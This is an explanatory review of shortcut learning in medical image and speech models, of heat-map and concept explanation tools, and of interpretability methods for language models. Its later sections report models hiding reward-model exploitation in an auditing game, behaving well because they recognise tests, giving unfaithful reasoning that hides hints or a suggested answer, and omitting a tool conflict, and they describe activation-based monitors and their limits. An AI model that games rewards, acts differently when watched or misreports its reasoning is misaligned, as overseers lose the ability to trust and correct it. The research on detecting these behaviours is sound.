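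DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether the gap came from a concept shift, a difference in what counted as positive. Published X-rays may show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish hospitals counted anyone with a positive laboratory test. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. They also found that swapping the left-right markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is direct evidence that the networks used the markers.

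### Shortcuts that keep working

A shortcut does no visible harm while its correlation holds. In the worked example, the network would still do better than the sign alone if it were used at another hospital where the marker matched the diagnosis in 92% of cases. The sign would be the better choice only if that figure fell below 90%.

An external test can fail to detect shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside data as on their own. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of data, a network can rely on it and still pass. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. That seems likely, but they directly measured only the half of performance lost on outside data, not how much of the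 remainder came from shortcuts.

A system can also be useless even when the correlation it relies on holds everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapsed lung. The network might do well at every hospital that treats the condition. But a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has no tube yet, so the network might miss the collapsed lung when the patient still needs a diagnosis. Average accuracy would hide this if most X-rays in the test came from patients already under treatment.

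Badgeley and colleagues argue for tolerating some of these rules. They say a system that works entirely on its own can benefit from using facts about the patient and the hospital, whether or not anyone knows it does. This is reasonable while the hospital's routines stay the same, but a new scanner or a different way of sorting patients could break the link between those facts and the right answer without warning.

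A wrong rule can also make predictions worse when a doctor combines the system's score with other information. A doctor who knows that a patient is elderly and has fallen may treat the score as independent evidence, although the system has already inferred some of the same facts from the image. In a simulation of this, a formula that assumes independence reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss is small, but it occurs even when every correlation holds.

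### Diagnosis without the lungs or the voice

More recent studies remove the part of the data that should matter and check whether a model can still give the right answer. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from Spain. They trained separate networks on full images, on images of the lungs alone, and on images with the lungs blacked out. In one version they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs, to hide their outline as well.

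Even the networks trained on images without the lungs did well. Across the different kinds of masking, AUCs for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, were between 0.85 and 0.93. The lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than this information. Networks trained on full images also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

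Some of this may not be spurious. Fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the masked area, and illness may affect how a patient sits or stands. Also, a network trained on full images had no training examples of two lungs on a black background, so a poor score on such images may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Still, it is hard to see how a sound rule for pneumonia could work without the lungs in the image.

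The same method gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, close to chance, while those that saw only the disc reached up to 0.78. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two patient groups, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to size, though disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

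Clinical speech recordings seem to have a similar problem. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cite an earlier result in which a model detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings. They tested five other datasets, four of which involve a diagnosis, using full recordings, the first second of each recording, and only the passages without speech. The table gives the range of weighted F1 scores across three ways of turning sound into numbers. Weighted F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

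| Condition (dataset) | Full recording | Without speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Depression (DAIC-WOZ) | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
| Parkinson's (NeuroVoz) | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Parkinson's (MDVR-KCL) | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |

Models detected dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, more easily when nobody was speaking. The most important features were related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But the dataset has only 15 speakers, so the models were tested on about three of them. The depression result is weaker than it looks because about three-quarters of the participants are not depressed, so a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The models' scores show that they learned little from either version of the recordings, so we can't infer much about which cues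 they used.

NeuroVoz is more troubling, because it has more than a hundred speakers, roughly half of them with Parkinson's, and its creators report recording everyone with the same equipment and in the same surroundings. In the other Parkinson's dataset, the models did much better with speech than without, as they should. One of the three noise-reduction methods reversed that result, which suggests how unstable scores on 37 speakers are. The fifth dataset contains only people who stutter, and the models identified where they were recorded from silence alone, with a score of up to 0.89. Breathing and pauses, which might carry some real information about illness, cannot easily explain how the models identified the location.

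### Models trained without labels

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which one developer trains on a large collection of data and others adapt to particular tasks. The original training often uses no labels such as diagnoses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, the preprint of a 2025 journal article, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found shortcuts in models trained without labels, even though they had no diagnosis for a marker to match.

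The researchers used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to build a COVID-19 classifier from two collections of X-rays. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. It correctly classified every image in the NIH collection, which were all negative. In the other collection, which had both positive and negative images, it wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients. An explanation tool traced these errors to the foundation model, which represented two X-rays of infected patients as similar because both had writing on them.

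The general-purpose model CLIP also relied on text. It learns by matching images to captions, and writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. Reading a logo therefore makes sense for CLIP's original task and becomes a shortcut only when someone uses the model to classify trucks. When the researchers put a logo on every truck picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two models trained by other methods, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the learning method causes these shortcuts more than the data do. But CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two models, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

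The researchers' clearest example of failure was a system that inspects manufactured goods by comparing each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products. It missed 4% of defective items. When the researchers changed the software that shrinks the pictures to a standard size, the images improved but the system missed 26%. Its scores had depended partly on fine graininess in the background, which the new software smoothed away.

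A flaw in a foundation model can reach every system built on it. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of patients' sex, age and race in the numbers that several large image models produce from chest X-rays. They tested 13 of the roughly 20 detection methods in their software, but three of those also gave positive results on random data. Of the other ten, between three and five detected sex in one collection of X-rays, and two or three did in another. So information about sex is probably there, though most of the methods did not find it. A system built on these models could use it as a shortcut, but its presence does not show that any system does.

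### Do larger models and more varied data solve the problem?

More data of the same kind will not help. Among 20 patients from the training hospital, the sign might by chance agree with the diagnosis more often than the marker does, but among 20,000 the marker will almost certainly agree with it more often.

More varied data can help. In the worked example, if a fraction s of the training patients come from the original hospital and the rest from elsewhere, the marker is correct in 0.95s + 0.50(1 − s) of cases. This falls below the sign's 90% once more than a ninth of the patients come from elsewhere, and the sign becomes the better rule. But the calculation assumes that the network cannot tell the hospitals apart, and Zech and colleagues showed that this is very easy to do. A network that can tell them apart will do better still by following the marker at the original hospital and the sign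 at the others. At a hospital it has never seen, it will follow one rule or the other depending on which of the old hospitals the new images resemble.

In the pneumonia study, the network trained on two hospital systems scored much lower in Indiana than on its home test. But its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was still higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on one system alone. The small number of cases makes this ranking uncertain, but the more varied training data may well have improved the network while also inflating its home test score.

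How the data were collected seems to matter more than the number of sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two COVID-19 networks with training sets of similar size. One was trained on COVIDx, a public dataset in which infected and uninfected patients' X-rays differ in contrast and sharpness. It had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The other was trained on X-rays from a single health system, Henry Ford, which had collected both groups in the same hospitals over the same months. It scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data. Choosing between the networks by their scores on their own test sets would have favored the one that did much worse on outside data.

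Taking all the X-rays from one region is not enough to prevent shortcuts if the images of infected and uninfected patients still come from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from around Valencia, expecting fewer shortcuts, but it also scored well on X-rays from that region and poorly on those from elsewhere. The infected patients' images came from several hospitals during the pandemic, while the uninfected patients' images came from one hospital in an earlier period.

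There is less evidence on model size. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models in case large ones were more prone to shortcuts, but the gap did not shrink. Zhang and colleagues altered the contrast or sharpness of half of a set of normal X-rays and trained five types of network, with between 8 million and 138 million parameters, to tell the halves apart. All five learned to, and then separated infected from uninfected patients perfectly when the researchers altered one group's X-rays in the same way. Because the training images contained no disease, the experiment shows that networks of these sizes can learn such a shortcut, but not that they would rely on it when a real sign of disease was also present. D'Amour and Heller report that the differences between random seeds persisted in a much larger model that had first learned from 300 million pictures. None of these experiments tested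 the largest general-purpose models of 2026.

A better model can help by detecting the genuine sign more reliably. If sharper images raised the sign's agreement with the diagnosis from 90% to 97%, its weight would rise from 2.20 to 3.48, and the network would follow the sign over the marker even at the training hospital, where the marker is still 95% reliable. This may partly explain why the Australian hip-fracture model did so well, since it received images of the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the Mount Sinai model received whole X-rays reduced to 299 by 299. Higher resolution alone would not guarantee the same result, because it can also make differences between scanners easier to detect.

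## Can explanation tools reveal a wrong reason nobody suspected?

An explanation tool, unlike a dedicated test, might reveal a fault that nobody suspected, because a person who sees what a model relied on may notice that it used an irrelevant feature. This has happened with real models, usually when the feature was easy to see. In controlled experiments, people using these tools have found planted faults mainly when they knew what to look for.

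### What the tools compute

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. For images, software usually shows these numbers as a heat map. The simplest method uses gradients. If F(x) is a model's score for pneumonia and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, the map shows

|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

which is how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Gradients can be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image and adds up the gradients on the way to the real one. Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the network's layers and keeps only the positive signals.

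LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's internals. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, apply methods of this kind to sound recordings as follows:

1. Cut the recording into segments of a tenth of a second.
2. Make about 3,000 copies, silencing a random 20% to 40% of the segments in each or replacing them with noise.
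3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from which segments are intact.

If the formula is a weighted sum, as in LIME, each weight gives the importance of one segment. SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model's score for "truck" is 0.1 for a blank picture, 0.5 with only the truck visible, 0.6 with only a logo visible and 0.9 with both. The logo adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The truck's is 0.35. With many features there are too many orders to try, so a version called Kernel SHAP estimates the values from masked copies like those above.

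Bolaños and colleagues tested their approach by adding a cough to every "happy" clip in a collection of emotional speech. The network's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, and the researchers used the explanations to show the cough's influence. They already knew about the cough, but an explanation is harder to check when nobody knows the right one. A common check is to delete the segments that a tool ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. On recordings of drum sounds, SHAP ranked best on this check but worst when its explanations were compared with the known positions of the relevant drum hits.

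Concept tests measure how much a model's output depends on a property that a person has named, such as "has a hospital tag". In the best-known method, TCAV, a researcher collects pictures with and without the property and records the activity they produce in one of the network's inner layers. A simple classifier finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two groups. For each picture of the class being studied, the researcher then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures whose class score would rise.

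Influence methods rank the training examples by their effect on a particular answer. For a test case x_t and a training example xᵢ, the formula is

influence = −∇L(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ)

Here L is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how much the loss on the test case would change if the training example were given slightly more weight. The estimate doesn't require retraining the model, but it can be inaccurate for deep networks.

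Some models need none of these tools, because a person can read the rule itself. A generalised additive model adds up a separate function of each variable:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each function can have any shape, and a reader can look at its graph to see how the variable affects the score.

### Asthma and the copyright tag

One of the best-known discoveries of an unsuspected fault came from a readable model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method produced written rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

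That pattern was real. Patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was good enough that they died less often than other patients. The data did not reflect this extra care. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that made them appear low-risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they couldn't see.

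Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model trained on data from about 14,000 patients. The model was about as accurate as less readable methods. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. Doctors could correct or remove the term for each of these factors without changing the rest of the model.

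An accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma rule, since the rule predicted deaths correctly for patients who received the usual care. Nobody had to suspect asthma to find the rule, because the model displays the effect of every variable. But the reader had to know enough medicine to find the result strange. The method also depends on variables that mean something to a person. An additive model of an X-ray would have a separate graph for each pixel, and nobody could learn much from those.

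*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the classic discovery for images, that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. The classifier was of a type common before deep networks. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and heat maps for many of the horse pictures were brightest over it, in a bottom corner. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

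Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps. A person then needs to look at only a few from each group. For horses, the program found four groups. In two of them the classifier relied on the tag, and in the others it relied on a horse with its rider or on the fences and other surroundings of show jumping.

The horse tag was a favourable case for this kind of tool. It was visible, took up a small area, and appeared in enough pictures that anyone who examined a few dozen heat maps would probably come across it. It also clearly had nothing to do with a horse's anatomy.

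### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To find out whether explanation tools would help her, they trained models with known faults on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog.

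In each task, they added an artificial signal to all the training pictures of one class. For the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty class. The signal was a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then confirmed that each model had become faulty by calculating its spurious score:

spurious score = P(the model chooses the linked class after the signal is added, given that it did not choose that class before)

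If the tag makes a model change its answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 X-rays that it had put in other classes, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.10 for all of them. They could then compare the explanations of the two kinds of model, using three measures:

- **Known signal:** For pictures that contain the signal, how closely does the faulty model's explanation match an ideal one that highlights only the signal? A high score is good.
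- **Cause for concern:** For pictures without the signal, how similar are the explanations of the faulty and sound models? A high score is bad, because nothing would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** For pictures that contain the signal, how similar is the sound model's explanation to the faulty model's? A high score is bad, because the tool would cast suspicion on a model that ignores the signal.

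The researchers measured the visual similarity of heat maps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They also compared the sound model's map with the ideal map that highlights only the signal. The table shows this second version of the false-alarm measure beside the known-signal measure for models trained with the tag.

| Heat map method | Hand X-rays: faulty model | Hand X-rays: sound model | Dogs: faulty model | Dogs: sound model |
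|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it, and for the dogs the difference was very small. With the plain gradient, the model that ignored the tag produced a map closer to the ideal map of a faulty model than the faulty model did. An engineer who saw a bright patch over the tag would have good reason to investigate but very little evidence that the model was faulty.

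The maps did much worse with the blurred background. Known-signal scores were between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. The appendix has a second set of figures for the hand X-rays, apparently for the same comparison, in which the blur scores are between 0.49 and 0.92. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets, so it's unclear how badly the maps failed.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret than the paper's conclusions suggest. For hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps of faulty and sound models did differ. But two sound models trained from different random seeds might differ as much, and an engineer with a single model has nothing to compare it with. A heat map also cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, even if its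 absence affected the answer.

This measure describes the worst case, in which the engineer never looks at a picture containing the signal. In practice, an ordinary test set would usually contain the tags too, which is how the horse tag was found. Even then, she might not recognise the tag as the problem, given the false alarms.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models, so an engineer with a sensible list of medical concepts would have had no warning. A related method, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures tested and did not work for the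 stripes or blur.

Influence rankings were useful only if the engineer chose a test picture with the signal in it. The top training examples then tended to contain the signal too. The rankings could also make a faulty model look healthy. A common check is whether the most influential examples belong to the same class as the test picture, and a faulty model can do well on it because all the training pictures with the signal come from one class.

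### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

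| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful tool should lead people to reject the faulty model. The median fell below the midpoint only when people had both the warning and the TCAV results. The researchers conclude that none of the tools was effective without a warning.

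Without a warning, people who saw any of the three explanations rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 from people who saw none, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With influential examples, the sound model also got a 3, so they may have made people more cautious about both models. Heat maps and TCAV seem to have made people slightly more suspicious of the faulty model in particular. Still, a rating of 3 would not have kept the faulty model out of use, and differences of one point are not very reliable here. With a warning but no explanation, people rated the faulty model above the sound one.

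The participants were judging dogs, and about a quarter of them were unfamiliar with machine learning. Clinicians who look at heat maps of X-rays have more relevant knowledge, but they may also be more willing to trust the machine.

### A program that can read the heat maps

These results don't show whether the explanations contain no sign of the fault or people fail to see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to find out which by replacing the human reader with a second neural network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to sort explanations into "faulty" and "sound", then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% is no better than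 guessing.

The table gives the range of scores across three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture) in two collections of computer-generated shapes.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

In the three-dimensional collection, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heat maps of pictures that lacked the signal and did not belong to the class linked to it. A model's reliance on a shortcut apparently leaves traces throughout its explanations, but people see nothing unusual in such maps.

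Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures in the 2022 study. When they applied the known-signal measure to artificial heat maps, the ideal map scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, while their own classifier scored 51% on the noise. Their warning about visual similarity is fair, though the problem may be worse for simple shapes on plain backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images typically score close to zero.

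The reply shows that the information exists, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to get it. Its title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations, yet the classifier learned from 70 models that the researchers had deliberately given the fault it was meant to detect. The engineer can't build 70 examples of a fault she doesn't suspect. A classifier that learned from tags and stripes and could then detect a blur would be much more useful to her.

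Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if a post hoc explanation matched a model completely, the model would no longer be opaque. They conclude that any post hoc explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. They recommend using models that people can read directly and having experts in the field check the outputs.

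The first half of this argument is sound, but a partial explanation can still be useful. The heat maps of horses left out most of what the classifier did, but they suggested a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere. Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for debugging. Their alternative also has a weakness, because experts who compared the pneumonia model's predictions with the recorded deaths would have found nothing wrong with its treatment of asthma.

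### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers designed heat maps mainly for models that sort inputs into classes. With language models, they increasingly study activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes between its input and output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these lists into readable text. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

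The method uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy takes an activation h and writes a description z. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained the copies on ordinary summaries of text, which kept the descriptions in plain English.

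This method has helped to explain at least one odd behaviour that was already visible but had a cause nobody had in mind. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply and before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

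In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would have assumed that the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that figure. A separate method, which traces how internal signals affect the output, supported this account.

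A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests for harmful behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the text descriptions showed signs of Opus 4.6 recognising a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

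### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions often contain invented details. For the opening of a poem about a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a passage were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, so for claims about its reasoning they look for support from other methods.

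One such method is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned this plan a line in advance. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, converted the new text back into an activation and inserted the difference into the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The description had evidently captured some, but not all, of what affected the output.

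The most direct test of whether explanation tools can find unsuspected faults is an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the text descriptions of the model's internals and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for examining those internals.

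That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Success also depended on which layer the researchers read. Descriptions from a layer near the middle of the network included the hidden motive, while those from a later layer included individual habits but not what connected them. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong can't tell in advance which layer to choose.

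### Monitoring models in use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues describe the new aim as solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team made a similar change. It used to concentrate on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how they interact, and now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have had more success turning its internal activity into text.

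Other ways of reading activations are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The latest version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although the researchers call it preliminary.

In May 2026 Anthropic considered that text descriptions needed too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because each activation requires hundreds of words or word fragments of output. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was using monitors based on tools that turn activity into text to check models in use. Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The invented details and the missed motive in the auditing game make that plausible. Such errors in a monitor would waste its operators' time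 on invented problems and give them false confidence when it missed real ones.

The need for such monitors is still growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't understand well.

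Monitoring at scale also makes unsuspected reasons harder to find. A researcher who reads a few descriptions may notice an unexpected word, as happened with "Russian". But nobody can read the descriptions for millions of conversations, so a program has to select which ones to review, and someone has to tell it what to look for. To count signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for an automatic grader and checked its decisions against 186 descriptions they had graded by hand. The grader agreed with them 97% of the time, but they had built it to find only that kind of hidden reason.

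## Can a language model's stated reasons be trusted?

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can give its reasons in words. Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and almost any model will give reasons afterwards if a user asks. The model produces both kinds of text as it produces any other, by calculating a likely next word from the words so far. Most of each calculation never appears in the text, so the stated reasons are not a record of the computation.

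Stated reasons can go wrong in two ways. First, the steps can be invalid even though the answer is right. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, which is wrong. Second, the steps can be valid but have played no part in producing the answer, as when a pupil copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out correct working. A careful reader can catch an invalid step, but can't tell from correct working alone that it was added after the answer was copied.

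### Right answers with invalid steps

In competition mathematics, invalid steps behind right answers seem fairly uncommon. *Reasoning Jury* reports 0.17 fatal defects per correct solution, so at most 17% of the correct solutions contained one. But a bad argument rarely produces the exact number a contest problem asks for, whereas even a worthless argument can reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time.

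Stated reasons may be less reliable in practical tasks. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models adjusted a compiler and a machine-learning program and explained their choices. In the task where the models could observe little of what caused the results, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations matched the measurements. In the other task, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices worked. The combined difference of about 61 points has a confidence interval from 33 to 91, so the sizes are very uncertain. A model can also find a good setting by trial and error, so a wrong explanation of why the setting works is not quite the same as an invalid reasoning step.

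### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example of valid steps that played no part is a simple addition. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found a different process inside the network, with two paths running side by side:

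- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other path dealt only with last digits. It used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The network then combined the two results, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

To find these paths, the researchers broke the network's internal activity into "features", each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and traced how the features affected each other and the answer. They worked out what each feature did by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated it.

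They also tested whether the last-digit feature affected the output. The same feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

This kind of tracing recovers only part of a computation, and the researchers say that in many other cases they couldn't satisfactorily explain the computation this way. But the intervention is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit feature, which its explanation doesn't mention. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through whatever changes to its weights gave correct sums. "Carry the one" is a good justification for 95,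 but it could mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because carrying works for numbers of any length and a rough estimate plus a memorised digit may not.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can also be unfaithful. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8 (the true value is about 0.76), but inside the network it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to reach those instead. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and the suggestions did not change its result.

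### Hidden hints

Researchers cannot trace the internals behind every answer, so most tests of faithfulness work from outside. The usual design resembles Pfungst's experiments in changing one thing and watching the response:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
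3. If the answer switches to that option, assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Šekrst gives the same study's rate as well under 20%, which may refer to particular kinds of hint.

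Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it 10,276 times. The table shows the share of those switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

| Hint | Strict judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
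| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

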